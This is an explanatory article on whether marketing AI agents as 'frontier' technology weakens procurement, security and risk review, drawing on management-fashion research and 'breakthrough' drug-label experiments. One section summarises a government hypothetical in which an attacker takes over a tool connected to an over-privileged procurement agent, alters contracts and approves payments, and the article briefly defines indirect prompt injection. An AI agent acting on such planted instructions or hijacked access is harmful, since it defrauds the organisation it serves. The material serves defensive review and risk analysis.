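# Does novelty framing weaken organizational review of AI agent deployments?

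## What novelty framing and organizational review mean, and how one could weaken the other

Organizational review is the set of procurement, security and risk checks that most organizations carry out on a new technology before using it. A buyer looks at the price and the contract, a security analyst looks at what data the supplier will hold, and a manager signs off on any remaining risk. Novelty framing means presenting a technology as so new or transformative that ordinary rules seem not to fit it. The worry is that people who hear a technology described this way will check it less thoroughly or not at all. At present, this worry is mainly about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools, accounts or other software.

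### The label and the claim behind it

The vocabulary of novelty is easy to find in the market for AI agents. OpenAI (2026) launched a product called Frontier in February 2026 and told customers in the launch text that "the way work gets done has changed". Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises*, describes it as a platform for building and managing agents that can run other business software, such as Salesforce and Workday. Microsoft, in *Building the Frontier Firm*, tells its sales partners that agents let organizations "operate in fundamentally new ways". Public bodies also use the word "frontier", and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* the aim of a secure "Agentic Frontier". Researchers use the term in a more technical sense. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri,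 Tariq and colleagues (2026) define frontier AI as advanced, general-purpose systems at the limits of current capability.

A label becomes novelty framing only when the listener infers from it that the usual rules don't apply, and sellers do not always invite that inference. Microsoft, for example, markets a software bundle as "the Frontier Suite" but also talks about deploying agents securely and governing them consistently. The inference can also lead to more oversight. Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Trust OS* that compliance methods designed for predictable web applications cannot find or validate AI systems, and they conclude that companies should monitor AI continuously.

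The claim that AI agents are new is partly true, which makes it harder to handle. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) separates risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in login mechanisms, from risks that come from the model inside. One of the latter is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries nonetheless advise organizations to handle agents within their established security frameworks, because AI systems still run on ordinary software, hardware and networks. The error to look for is therefore a reviewer dropping familiar checks because some of an agent's risks are new.

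### An agent that prepares payments

Anthropic (2026), responding to NIST's request, wrote that "AI agent" has no settled definition yet. NIST uses a practical definition in which an agent consists of at least one generative AI model and software that equips the model with tools for taking actions. NIST limits its inquiry to systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves. That ability matters most to a reviewer, since the damage an agent can do depends heavily on which accounts it can use.

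An imaginary manufacturer has a few hundred suppliers. A manager in its accounts department wants an agent that reads the supplier mailbox, picks out the invoices, matches each to a purchase order and drafts a payment for a human to release. The agent needs to read that one mailbox and the purchase orders, and to create draft payments. It does not need to release money or change a supplier's bank details.

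The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners wrote a hypothetical scenario that comes close to this. An organization gives a procurement agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems "to reduce friction", and checks the agent's permissions only at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and inherits all of that access. The attacker alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because every action runs under the agent's trusted identity. The mundane question of permissions matters more here than how capable the model is.

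### An ordinary review, step by step

The sequence is fairly standard, though details differ between organizations and several checks often run in parallel. US bank regulators set out much the same stages for outside suppliers in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final guidance on third-party risk management* (2023), from planning and due diligence through contract negotiation to ongoing monitoring. The software company GitLab and several American universities publish their internal procedures, so readers can see who does what.

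Organizational review begins when the employee who wants the tool, usually called the business owner, fills in a request form with the purpose, the cost and the data involved. A line manager can decline to back the request. The answers on the form shape the rest of the review. Under its *Software Request Security Review*, for example, San Diego State University runs a formal security review if the software touches confidential or internal data, connects to university systems or is a free plug-in. In the payments example, the manager making the request could describe the tool as "software with access to supplier email and the payment system" or as a "frontier AI pilot". The second description is vaguer about access, and might send the request to an innovation team that reviews requests less strictly.

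Purchasing staff, finance and lawyers then examine the deal. GitLab requires competing bids for new spending above $25,000, allows its lawyers three to 21 days to review the contract, and won't release a purchase order until the approvals are in. Its buyers won't hurry a request just because the supplier wants a signature today, though they will consider hurrying to avoid a specific loss, such as a $45,000 price rise after Friday. If the payments agent is presented as a frontier product, the accounts manager can say no comparable supplier exists, which removes the case for bids. The lawyers might also accept the seller's terms on liability because nobody has settled what normal terms are.

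When most people talk about review, they mean the security assessment. Under GitLab's *Security Third Party Risk Management*, analysts sort requests by how sensitive the data is. For a cloud service that handles sensitive data, they want an independent audit of the supplier's controls, evidence of a penetration test (a commissioned attempt to break in) and a connection to the company's own login system. They can deny a new supplier that falls short. Under Appalachian State University's *IT Acquisitions Process*, the security office only advises, and the teams that run applications and infrastructure approve or deny requests. An analyst who sees the frontier label could decide that a young company cannot reasonably be expected to have an audit report yet, and accept a good demonstration instead. The analyst could equally respond by asking for prompt-injection tests in addition to the usual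 evidence.

Someone has to take responsibility for the weaknesses that remain. At GitLab, the business owner can go ahead despite a known deficiency, but must justify the decision in writing, commit to a dated repair plan and get approval from a vice-president and the IT department. SDSU sends difficult requests up to its deputy chief information officer. In US federal practice, the person who signs off is the "authorizing official" under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). Any of these people can refuse. Novelty framing would influence them mainly by making the benefits seem larger. A manager who would never accept weak login controls in invoice software might accept them in an AI agent presented as transforming the finance department.

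IT administrators then create the account and set its permissions, ideally by the rule of least privilege, under which a user or program gets only the access its task needs. They can refuse a request for more access than the reviewers approved. This is probably the step with the most at stake for the payments agent. Someone who believes an agent needs freedom to show what it can do may ask for access to the entire mail system and the right to release payments, and an administrator without a written limit has little basis for refusing.

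Monitoring continues for as long as the tool is in use. GitLab reassesses its most important suppliers every 12 months, and its security staff can tell employees not to switch on a new AI feature in an approved product until they have assessed it. An existing supplier that no longer meets the standard may have to fix the problem or be dropped. Novelty framing could weaken monitoring if the payments agent remains a "pilot" for two years and never gets a reassessment date, or if staff dismiss its odd behaviour as normal for a new technology.

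### Four ways for a review to weaken

A bypass is a deployment that never reaches the reviewers. For example, the accounts manager signs up for the agent with a company card, clicks "accept" and uses a personal login to connect the mailbox. The University of Texas System forbids its departments from accepting click-through terms or buying software by card without review. Security staff use the term "shadow IT" for technology that employees use for work without approval, and "shadow AI" when it is an AI tool or agent.

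An exemption is a rule that excludes a whole class of technology from review. GitLab has a few, including one for field marketing events, where exchanging contact details is routine. US bank guidance that leaves out agentic AI is a more significant example. The manufacturer's innovation policy might exempt trials shorter than 90 days from security assessment.

A waiver drops or shortens a step for one particular request that would otherwise have to go through it. GitLab allows approval ahead of the security review when the business cannot wait, with a written notice to the owner and a vice-president. At Appalachian State University the chief information officer can excuse an urgent request from the IT review, but not from the review by the committee that oversees card payments. (The university's word for this is "exemption", but it concerns single requests.)

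Lenient review, in which reviewers ask for less evidence than usual, is the hardest to see from outside because a review does take place and the file shows an approval. A lighter check is not lenient in itself. For some software that a single employee uses, GitLab accepts a supplier's own answers to a questionnaire instead of an independent audit. Approving the payments agent on the same terms would be lenient.

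| Route | Evidence that would show it | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Network logs, card statements and connected apps, compared with the list of approved systems | Detect and block unapproved connections; make the approved path quicker |
| Exemption | The text of the rule and the reasons its drafters gave | Rewrite the rule or give it an end date |
| Waiver | Records of who skipped which step and why, for agents and for other software | A named approver, a deadline for the missing step, steps that nobody can waive |
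| Lenient review | What reviewers asked for in comparable cases, or an experiment | A minimum file of evidence set by data and access |

Confusing the routes wastes effort. A longer security questionnaire won't stop people from bypassing review, and may well lead to more bypasses. Software that detects unapproved tools doesn't help if the rules allow those tools.

### Explanations that do not need framing

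Agents may escape review for reasons unrelated to what they are called, most obviously price. Many purchasing controls start at a price threshold. GitLab requires no purchase order below $5,000, so an inexpensive subscription can fall below the threshold whether or not it is an agent. Organizations can review inexpensive software too. GitLab's *Individual Use Software* requires manager, security and privacy reviews even for single-user subscriptions. The University of Connecticut's *Software and Cloud Services Acquisition and Renewals Process* (2026) requires staff to file a $0.00 purchase request for free or trial software, solely so that reviewers see it.

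A closely related factor is how quickly developers can connect to a new model provider. Bandara and colleagues point out that this can take a single API request, whereas SDSU allows up to four weeks for a security review once the paperwork is complete. Staff may also have a need that approved tools don't meet, such as clearing a backlog of 600 invoices at the end of the month. Managers may hurry because competitors have adopted agents, which they can do without believing that the technology is exempt from the rules. And reviews may be thin because reviewers lack the expertise to know what to ask about an agent.

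These explanations lead to different predictions. If price or ease of connection is the cause, tools with boring names that are equally cheap and easy to connect should bypass review just as often. If the backlog of invoices is the cause, bypasses should fall when the company supplies an approved tool that does the job, however exciting the unapproved one sounds. If lack of expertise is the cause, reviews of any unfamiliar system should be thin, even when its seller describes it modestly, and training should fix them. Competitive pressure is the hardest to separate from framing, since talk of a frontier often persuades managers that they are falling behind. Framing may therefore weaken review by adding to competitive pressure, rather than as a separate cause.

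Novelty could also make reviewers stricter. A reviewer with no precedent has good reason to be careful, because approving a system that later pays a fraudster attracts more publicity than refusing one. Some existing procedures allow for extra scrutiny. At GitLab, for example, analysts may bring in the legal and corporate security teams before approving AI functions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks until standards and testing methods mature. A security team that took this advice literally would probably reject the payments agent.

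Both hypotheses can hold in the same company. The novelty label may lengthen the review of every submitted agent, and the longer wait may push other employees to deploy agents without review. Anyone who counted only completed reviews would miss those agents and conclude that the label had made the company more careful.

### Isolating the effect of framing

To measure the effect of the description alone, a researcher would have to keep the system and its access the same and change only the wording. For the payments agent, the researcher would prepare two request files with the same supplier, price, deadline, permissions and test results. One file would describe the agent as accounts-payable software that uses a language model, and the other would describe it as a frontier agent that will transform finance. Each reviewer would get one of the files at random, and the researcher would record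 how much evidence they ask for, which permissions they grant and whether they approve the request.

Both files must state what the system can do. Otherwise, the word "frontier" gives reviewers real information about capability, and it is reasonable for them to react to it. A third file that describes the agent as new without claiming it will be transformative would help separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of salesmanship.

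Such a test provides direct evidence about lenient review, and about waivers if reviewers can grant them. It cannot detect bypasses, because employees who bypass review never file a request. To study bypasses, researchers must offer staff the same tool under different descriptions and count how many ask for approval before connecting it. For exemptions, the drafting record will be more informative than any experiment, because only a handful of people write them, seldom and usually in committee.

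## Theories of technology fashion, and the company records that test them

Management researchers were studying a version of this question decades before AI agents went on sale. They asked why companies adopt techniques that bring no measurable benefit and then drop them a few years later. One answer is technology fashion, a passing shared belief that a technology is new, efficient and at the forefront of practice. If following a fashion brings rewards whether or not the technology works, managers have a reason to want quick approval.

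### How a technique comes to look like progress

Much of the early research on how innovations spread assumed that they benefit the companies that adopt them. Abrahamson (1991), in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, objected that this assumption obscures when inefficient innovations spread and when companies reject efficient ones. He argued that the processes behind good and bad adoptions can operate at the same time. A technique's popularity therefore doesn't show that it works.

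*Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) explains why management techniques become popular. Investors, employees and other stakeholders expect managers to use the most efficient means to important ends and to keep moving to new and improved techniques. It is often unclear which technique is most efficient, so managers have to settle for looking rational and progressive, which they can do by adopting whatever their stakeholders currently believe in. Consulting firms, management gurus, the business press and business schools supply these beliefs. They compete to sense what managers want next and to be first to describe a technique as the forefront of progress. The favoured technique has to change every few years, or there would seem to be no progress.

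His main example is the quality circle, a regular meeting in which workers discuss how to improve the product. Nearly a third of US organizations with more than 500 employees reported adopting quality circles between 1980 and 1982, and one estimate for the Fortune 500 was 90%. According to a later survey, more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that adopted them in the 1980s had given them up by 1987. The number of articles about quality circles also rose, then began to fall after 1983.

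Abrahamson thought managers follow fashions partly to learn about techniques that might solve real problems, which technical and economic changes keep creating. For example, an AI agent might clear a manufacturer's backlog of 600 unprocessed invoices, even if the agent is also fashionable.

Abrahamson's list of fashion setters leaves out technology vendors, who write much of the language about AI agents. Otherwise, his theory applies fairly well. It suggests that novelty framing could put pressure on reviewers, because an analyst who insists on an audit report from a young company may seem to be obstructing progress. This is an extrapolation, since Abrahamson wrote about managers and their stakeholders, not security analysts.

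### The bandwagon model

With Lori Rosenkopf, Abrahamson turned part of this argument into mathematics in *Institutional and Competitive Bandwagons* (1993). In a bandwagon, companies adopt because of how many others have adopted, not because of their own assessment. The model covers two kinds of pressure. Companies may fear looking different from the many that have adopted, or they may fear falling below average if their competitors turn out to profit. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson (1999), in *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*, restate the formula:

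B(i,k) = I(i) + A × n(k−1)

- I(i) is firm i's own estimate of the profit it would make from adopting. It is negative if the firm expects a loss.
- A is the level of ambiguity, or how unclear the returns are. It is the same for every firm, and in the 1999 simulations it runs from 0 to 1.
- n(k−1) is the number (or proportion) of firms that have adopted by the end of the previous round.
- B(i,k) is the firm's "bandwagon assessment" in round k, which combines its own estimate with the pressure from other firms' adoptions. The firm adopts if B is greater than zero.

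A decision-maker facing ambiguity may not know the options, the possible results, their odds, or even which result to aim for. This is worse than the ordinary uncertainty of a roulette player, who knows every possible result and its odds. A company buying its first AI agent plausibly faces ambiguity.

Suppose ten manufacturers are each considering the payments agent. Profit is measured in units of $100,000 so that A stays between 0 and 1. At A = 0.1, each earlier adopter adds $10,000 to every other firm's assessment, and at A = 0.04 it adds $4,000.

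| Firm | Own estimate | Adopts at A = 0.1 | Adopts at A = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$20,000 | Round 1 | Round 1 |
| 2 | +$5,000 | Round 1 | Round 1 |
| 3 | −$10,000 | Round 2 | Never |
| 4 | −$15,000 | Round 2 | Never |
| 5 | −$25,000 | Round 3 | Never |
| 6 | −$35,000 | Round 3 | Never |
| 7 | −$45,000 | Round 4 | Never |
| 8 | −$55,000 | Round 4 | Never |
| 9 | −$90,000 | Never | Never |
| 10 | −$120,000 | Never | Never |

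At first no firm has adopted the agent, so there is no pressure and only firms 1 and 2 buy it. At A = 0.1, those two adoptions add $20,000 to every other firm's assessment, which outweighs the losses that firms 3 and 4 expect, so they buy it too. Four adopters then add $40,000 and bring in firms 5 and 6, and six adopters add $60,000 and bring in firms 7 and 8. The process stops at eight adopters, because they add $80,000 and firm 9 expects to lose $90,000. Six of the eight adopters expected a loss. If all the estimates are right, the eight firms together lose $160,000.

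At A = 0.04, the first two adoptions add only $8,000. Firm 3 expects to lose $10,000, so it stays out, and so does every firm after it. The two adopters gain $25,000 between them. Both cases have the same agent and the same ten estimates, and differ only in how clear the returns are.

How far a bandwagon spreads also depends on how much the firms' estimates differ. If firms 3 and 4 had each expected to lose more than $20,000, the bandwagon would have stopped at two adopters even at A = 0.1. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson simulated 20 firms in which the average firm expected a loss. When all the firms had similar estimates, hardly any expected a profit, so no bandwagon started. Slightly more disagreement produced many adoptions. With a lot of disagreement, bandwagons tended to stall because the next firm in line was too pessimistic to adopt.

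Firm 8's staff correctly estimated that the agent would lose $55,000, but the firm bought it anyway. Of the four ways review can weaken, this most resembles a waiver, such as a vice-president signing off on a known deficiency. The model has no variable for how carefully a firm makes its estimate, so it can't represent a bypass or a lenient review. Novelty framing could affect ambiguity (A) if a seller persuades buyers that the usual measures of return don't apply to agents, but the two researchers treated ambiguity as given and did not model this.

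### Famous adopters and bad news

In the 1999 paper, the two researchers replaced the simple count of adopters with a count weighted by reputation:

B(i,k) = I(i) + A × Σ r(j)D(j,k−1)

Here r(j) is the reputation of firm j, and D(j,k−1) is 1 if firm j has adopted by the end of the previous round and 0 otherwise. The sum is over all firms.

Only two firms adopted in the earlier A = 0.04 case. The result changes if firm 1 is a famous manufacturer with a reputation of 3 and every other firm has a reputation of 1. The first two adopters then have a combined weight of 4 and add $16,000 instead of $8,000, which brings in firms 3 and 4. The combined weight rises to 6, which adds $24,000. Firm 5 expects to lose $25,000, so it narrowly stays out, and adoption stops at four firms instead of two.

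In the simulations, the first adopters' reputation mattered only at moderate ambiguity. Few firms adopted when ambiguity (A) was 0.05 or lower, and most adopted when it was high, regardless of who went first. Most firms adopted from about A = 0.40 when high-reputation firms went first, and from about A = 0.60 when low-reputation firms did.

The other addition was news about results. After a delay, firms learn earlier adopters' actual average profit and give it a weight of 1 − A. In the A = 0.1 case with equal reputations, if firms 1 and 2 each lose $30,000, the news takes $27,000 off every other firm's assessment. If it arrives before the third round, the $40,000 of pressure from four adopters shrinks to $13,000, firm 5 stays out and the bandwagon stops at four. If it arrives after the fourth round, eight firms have already bought the agent.

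In the simulations, bad news did not always stop a bandwagon. The length of the delay mattered only when ambiguity was between about 0.10 and 0.60. Below that range bandwagons were small, and above it pressure from other adopters outweighed the bad news. If ambiguity about AI agents is above that range, publishing other companies' losses would do little to slow adoption. But nobody has measured this ambiguity, and it may fall as companies gain experience.

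These simulations show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. The researchers deliberately chose an innovation that loses money on average and assumed that every firm sees every adoption. They also did not let firms abandon what they had adopted, although large numbers of real companies abandoned quality circles.

### When copying is sensible

A good reply to all this is that the other firms may know something. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson acknowledge this, citing the economist Abhijit Banerjee's model, in which firms treat the number of adopters as evidence of knowledge they lack. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Manager's Guide to IT Innovation Waves* refers to similar work on "informational cascades", in which each adoption signals likely benefits to others. Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, note that copying may just be an inexpensive way to find useful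 solutions when a technology is poorly understood. Moser (2011), in *Evaluating IT Fashion Investments regarding Risk and Return*, points out that companies that wait too long to invest can lose customers to competitors.

A simple calculation shows how strong the reply is. Suppose the payments agent is equally likely to be good or bad, and any company's trial gives the right answer two times out of three. Two companies get good results and adopt the agent, then a third gets a bad result. Given all three results, the agent is still twice as likely to be good as bad, so the third company is right to adopt it despite its own trial.

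The fourth company sees three adopters but only two useful trial results, because the third company would have adopted the agent whatever its own trial showed. There would still be only two useful results after a hundred more companies adopted it. If the agent is bad, there is a one in nine chance that the first two trials both give the wrong answer, and every later company then reasonably copies the mistake.

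Another manufacturer's experience with an agent is decent evidence that the agent matches invoices accurately. It is much weaker evidence about which mailbox the agent should read at the buyer's company, or whether it can change a supplier's bank details, because those depend on the buyer's own accounts and permissions. Copying another company's decision can reasonably shorten the business case for an agent, but it does not justify skipping the access review.

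### Mindful and mindless innovation

Swanson and Ramiller made much the same distinction in 2004. *The concept of mindfulness in information systems research*, a review of 64 papers, lists their essay among the works that brought the idea of mindfulness into research on corporate technology. A mindful company decides whether, when and how to adopt a technology by reasoning from its own facts and circumstances, while a mindless one shows no sign of such reasoning and adopts because everyone else is. The manufacturer would be mindful if it counted its invoices, worked out how many its staff match wrongly and listed the systems the agent has to reach, and mindless if it just pointed to a competitor's press release.

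The idea of organizational mindfulness comes from research on places such as nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, where learning by trial and error is too dangerous. Mindful organizations study near misses, distrust simple explanations and let the person with the most expertise decide, regardless of rank. In technology purchasing, the last habit would let a security analyst stop a vice-president's project.

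Following procedure can also be mindless. The psychologist Ellen Langer, who developed the concept of mindfulness for individuals, described mindless people as being "on automatic pilot", relying on old categories and routines. By that standard, an analyst is mindless if they send an agent's supplier the usual cloud-software questionnaire and never ask about prompt injection. Langer counted openness to novelty as part of mindfulness, so a mindful reviewer would ask more questions about an agent because it is new.

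Some of the evidence on mindfulness comes from banks and other financial firms. Wolf (2010), in *Determinants of Grid Assimilation in the Financial Services Industry*, surveyed IT decision-makers about grid computing, which links many computers to share heavy calculations. In 197 responses, pressure to imitate and professional norms both had a strong positive association with use, but coercive pressure, to Wolf's surprise, did not. All these firms had already adopted grid computing, so the survey concerns how extensively they used it after deciding to buy it.

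Wolf, Roman Beck and Immanuel Pahlke then surveyed senior IT managers at financial firms in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom during the 2007–2009 financial crisis, and received 302 complete responses. Firms under more pressure to imitate successful competitors reported stronger support from top management for new technology, especially in turbulent markets. In the more mindful firms, the direct link between imitation pressure and top management support disappeared. Those firms also reported more business value from the technology.

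This suggests that a company can resist a bandwagon, but the survey relies on managers' own accounts, and a manager who describes the firm as thoughtful may also be reluctant to say that it copies its competitors. *Mindfully Resisting the Bandwagon*, a policy letter from the same project, goes further and blames mindless use of IT for encouraging herd behavior before the crisis, because firms could execute trades in milliseconds without understanding what the trades implied. That may be true, but a survey of IT managers can't establish it.

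### What popular management techniques brought large companies

Company records avoid some of the problems of self-description. Staw and Epstein studied 100 of the largest US industrial corporations to see whether popular management techniques improved company performance, reputation or chief executive pay. They chose quality, teams and employee empowerment, three themes common in the business press of the early 1990s.

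They used a database of newspapers and magazines to measure each company's association with these themes in two ways. "Exposure" was the number of articles linking the company to the themes, adjusted for the company's size. "Focus" was the share of the company's press coverage that mentioned the themes. Because a company can talk about a technique without using it, they added a measure based on another team's interviews with managers. By that measure, 36 of the 100 companies had made serious use of total quality management, a company-wide programme for improving quality.

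The techniques did not improve financial performance, measured by returns on assets, equity and sales. Companies with more focus on the themes in 1994 did slightly worse in 1995. One additional percentage point of press coverage was associated with a fall of about a sixth of a standard deviation in performance. That association disappeared when the researchers looked at changes in performance over three to five years. Companies with serious quality programmes did no better or worse than the rest.

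Companies with serious quality programmes did, however, gain in reputation, which the researchers measured using *Fortune* magazine's annual survey of executives and financial analysts. The companies' average score was 6.67. Between 1991 and 1995, those with serious programmes gained about 0.35 points relative to the others, or around 40% of a standard deviation, after adjustments for size, financial performance and earlier reputation. Greater press exposure had a smaller effect of roughly 0.15 points for each unit of the index, in addition to the effect of actually using the techniques.

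Chief executives' salary and bonus, which averaged about $2.2 million in 1995, also rose more at companies with greater press exposure, even when the researchers took earlier pay and company performance into account. Long-term pay, such as stock options, showed no such effect. Staw and Epstein suggest this is because companies usually tie long-term pay to results.

Association with the techniques impressed financial analysts, who assess companies for a living, about as much as it impressed other executives. The effect appeared in ratings of general admiration, innovativeness and management quality, but not in ratings of financial soundness, long-term investment value or use of assets. Specific questions apparently prevented the effect, even though expertise did not. This is only a hint that reviewers should have narrow questions to answer, because rating a company for a magazine is very different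 from approving software.

### What fashionable technology brought them

Quality circles and empowerment are ways of managing people, and companies can abandon them more easily than software that runs the business. Wang (2010), in *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, did a similar study of technology. He followed 109 large companies from the Fortune 500 lists of 1994 to 2003. All of them appeared in *Fortune*'s reputation survey and answered an annual survey about their technology budgets.

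Wang studied eight innovations that had each been fashionable for a time: application service providers (companies that rent out software over a network), business process reengineering, customer relationship management, data warehouses, e-commerce, enterprise resource planning, groupware and knowledge management. As in the earlier study, he separated companies that the press merely associated with a fashionable technology from companies that spent money on one.

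When a company's name appeared 1% more often alongside a technology whose popularity was rising, its reputation score was 0.52% higher the next year, even if it had not invested in that technology. For a company scoring 6.5 out of 10, that is about 0.03 points. Chief executives' salary and bonus also rose by about 0.27%.

Investment brought larger gains. Each $1 million spent on fashionable technology was associated with 0.66 more points of reputation and about $45,000 more in chief executive pay the following year, regardless of company performance. The reputation figure can't hold over a wide range, because it implies that $6 million would raise a company's score by almost four points on a ten-point scale. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, particularly since Staw and Epstein found much the same when they studied management techniques. Technologies past their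 peak popularity brought no gain in reputation, so the reward went to companies that adopted a technology while its popularity was still growing.

The results for financial performance were mixed. Companies that the press only mentioned did neither better nor worse. Those that invested more than their peers did worse the following year but better by the third. Wang attributes the early dip to disruption while companies put the systems in place, and notes that most of the eight innovations became a normal part of work.

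That recovery is evidence that fashionable technology isn't always wasteful. A committee that had rejected every fashionable system in the 1990s would have turned down enterprise resource planning and e-commerce. But returns on assets, equity and sales are poor measures of security. A company can profit from a system that gives too many people access to its data, at least until someone exploits that access.

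### From a motive to a weak review

Both studies of company records found that executives and companies can benefit from a fashionable technology before anyone knows whether it works, and sometimes when it does not. This gives people with authority a motive to hurry a review or overrule it. The rewards went to chief executives and to companies as a whole, so the motive fits waivers and lenient reviews better than bypasses by ordinary staff. An accounts manager who connects an agent with a personal login gets no better press and no bigger bonus, as far as these data show. (Executives may also use unapproved AI themselves, but that is a matter for surveys.)

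Companies may have less motive to rush a review than it seems. Wang found rewards in the following year's reputation score and pay, and a four-week security review would rarely delay a deployment enough to lose them. Companies also gained from press mentions alone, so a chief executive who only wants to look modern can announce a pilot without rushing the reviewers. The pressure on a review becomes serious when the company needs to show a working deployment, or when managers believe they will lose their lead if deployment is delayed by weeks.

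Neither study measured how companies reviewed technology. Wang's data cover press mentions, budgets, reputation, pay and financial returns. A company that spent six months checking a customer database would therefore look the same in the data as one that checked nothing, if both spent the same amount and received the same press. Moser cites Wang, among others, to support the claim that organizations neglect a balanced view of risk and return when they evaluate fashionable technology, though Wang's data do not record those evaluations.

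The early dip in performance is equally hard to interpret. Companies may have approved systems hastily, found that they did not suit them, and spent a year on repairs. They could just as easily have reviewed the systems thoroughly and seen performance dip while they retrained staff and moved data. A researcher would need the companies' purchasing and security files to tell which happened.

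## Experiments on whether a label changes judgment

Randomized experiments can separate the effect of a label from the effect of the technology it describes, which company records can't do. The closest test of a novelty label comes from medicine, where "breakthrough" is both a legal term and a word of praise.

### One lung cancer drug, five descriptions

Since 2012, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to designate a drug for a serious condition as a "breakthrough therapy" if preliminary evidence suggests that it may be much better than existing treatments. The company then gets extra guidance from FDA staff and can qualify for a faster review. It does not have to show that patients live longer. According to *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies*, two-thirds of breakthrough approvals between 2013 and 2023 relied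 on surrogate markers, such as a shrinking tumour, that stand in for a real benefit.

In *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language*, Krishnamurti, Woloshin and colleagues (2015) tested how members of the public interpret the word "breakthrough". They recruited 597 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and gave each person one of five versions of a short text about a lung cancer drug. The facts came from an FDA press release about a real drug. They included tumour shrinkage in about half the patients, an effect lasting seven months, and side effects including diarrhoea, nausea and vomiting (Doyle, *FDA's 'breakthrough drug' terminology confuses the public*).

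The Hospitalist's *Word choice affects public perception of drugs* sets out how the versions differed:

- **Facts only:** the drug met the criteria for breakthrough designation, but the text did not use the word.
- **Promising:** the same facts, plus the word "promising".
- **Breakthrough:** the same facts, plus the word "breakthrough".
- **Tentative explanation:** the "breakthrough" text, plus a statement that the FDA had approved the drug because it shrank tumours, that nobody had established an improvement in survival or symptoms, and that continued approval "may be contingent" on further trials.
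- **Definitive explanation:** the same statement, with "is contingent" instead of "may be contingent".

In the facts-only group, 11% rated the drug "very" or "completely" effective, compared with 23% of the group that saw one of the two words and 25% of the group that saw the other. News reports disagree about which word goes with which figure. The medical news outlet AJMC gives the 25% to "breakthrough", while The Hospitalist lists the words in the opposite order. If the five groups were equal in size, these shares represent about 13 people in the facts-only group and 27 to 30 in each of the other two. The words also increased the share who thought the evidence was strong or extremely strong, from 43% to about 60%.

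This is good evidence that a label can change people's judgment without adding information, because all participants had the same facts about the drug. "Promising" had about as much effect as "breakthrough", although it has no legal meaning and is just a word the FDA uses in press releases. A word like "frontier", which no regulator awards, could therefore have an effect too. However, participants knew that the FDA had approved the drug, and no comparable authority vouches for most AI agents.

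The explanations reduced a specific error. In the "breakthrough" group, 31% wrongly believed that the drug had been "proven to save lives", compared with 16% of those who read the tentative explanation ("may be") and 10% of those who read the definitive one ("is"). The difference between the two explanations amounts to about seven people and could easily be chance. The drop from 31% is more convincing, but the test was fairly easy because the explanations contained the answer, and at least 10% of the people who read them still got the question wrong.

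### What physicians and pharmacists made of the word

A year later, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues put similar questions about the FDA's "breakthrough" designation to American internists and to specialists in endocrinology, haematology and infectious diseases. They contacted 1,148 physicians and 692 responded, according to Deak (2016), *What do doctors know about FDA drug approval standards*. Fierce Pharma's *What does 'breakthrough' mean to docs and consumers* reports that 77% thought the designation meant there was "high-quality evidence" that the drug was more effective than current treatments. About half thought a drug needed strong evidence, such as a randomized trial, to get it.

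These answers suggest that even experts may be influenced by a label, but they don't measure the label's effect. A physician can misunderstand a legal term and still read a drug's trial results carefully.

Kesselheim's team also ran a randomized comparison that tests the effect on judgment more directly. *Physicians Lack Understanding of What 'Breakthrough' Designation Means, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2016) describes four versions of a mock press release about a lung cancer drug. One gave only the facts, and another called the drug a breakthrough but warned that its effect on survival was unknown. Of the physicians who read only the facts, 61% thought the evidence of benefit was strong, compared with 48% of those who read the version with the label and the warning, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Survey finds most physicians do not understand FDA approval process*. The warning seems to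 have more than offset any confidence the label added.

Pharmacists know more about drug approval, and Herink, Johnston and colleagues (2022), in *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, put the same questions to them. About two-thirds knew that the designation requires only preliminary evidence, compared with 45% of the physicians in 2016. Yet 63% were fairly or very certain that a breakthrough drug represents a major advance. These two groups must overlap, so more than a quarter of the pharmacists knew the evidence was preliminary and were confident in the drug anyway. (Fewer than one in ten of the pharmacists contacted took part, so the exact shares may not hold for the profession.)

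This result is more worrying than ignorance of the definition, because someone at a manufacturer could know that "frontier" is a marketing word and still expect more from an agent labeled "frontier". Training reviewers to recognize the word might not change what they expect.

### A choice question that exaggerates the effect

In the 2015 trial, 92% of participants chose a "breakthrough" drug over an alternative for a potentially deadly condition. This is the trial's least useful result because the two options differed in more than the label. According to the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *FDA "Breakthrough Drugs"*, one option was a breakthrough drug newly approved by the FDA, while the other had shown "some early promise" but had not been shown to improve survival or symptoms. Both descriptions fit a breakthrough drug, but only the second contains bad news, so a sensible person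 who had never heard of the designation would choose the first.

Later surveys let us estimate how much this mattered. In *Physician Perceptions of the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy Designation*, Paquin, Boudewyns and colleagues (2022) asked 2,126 American physicians to make a similar choice, but described the unlabelled drug more favourably.

| Survey | Participants | Description of the unlabelled drug | Chose the "breakthrough" drug |
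|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurti and colleagues | Public, published 2015 | Early promise, no proven improvement in survival or symptoms | 92% |
| Kesselheim and colleagues | Physicians, published 2016 | Early promising results, no proven improvement in survival or symptoms | 94% |
| Herink and colleagues | Pharmacists, 2019 | Same as for the 2016 physicians | 88.5% |
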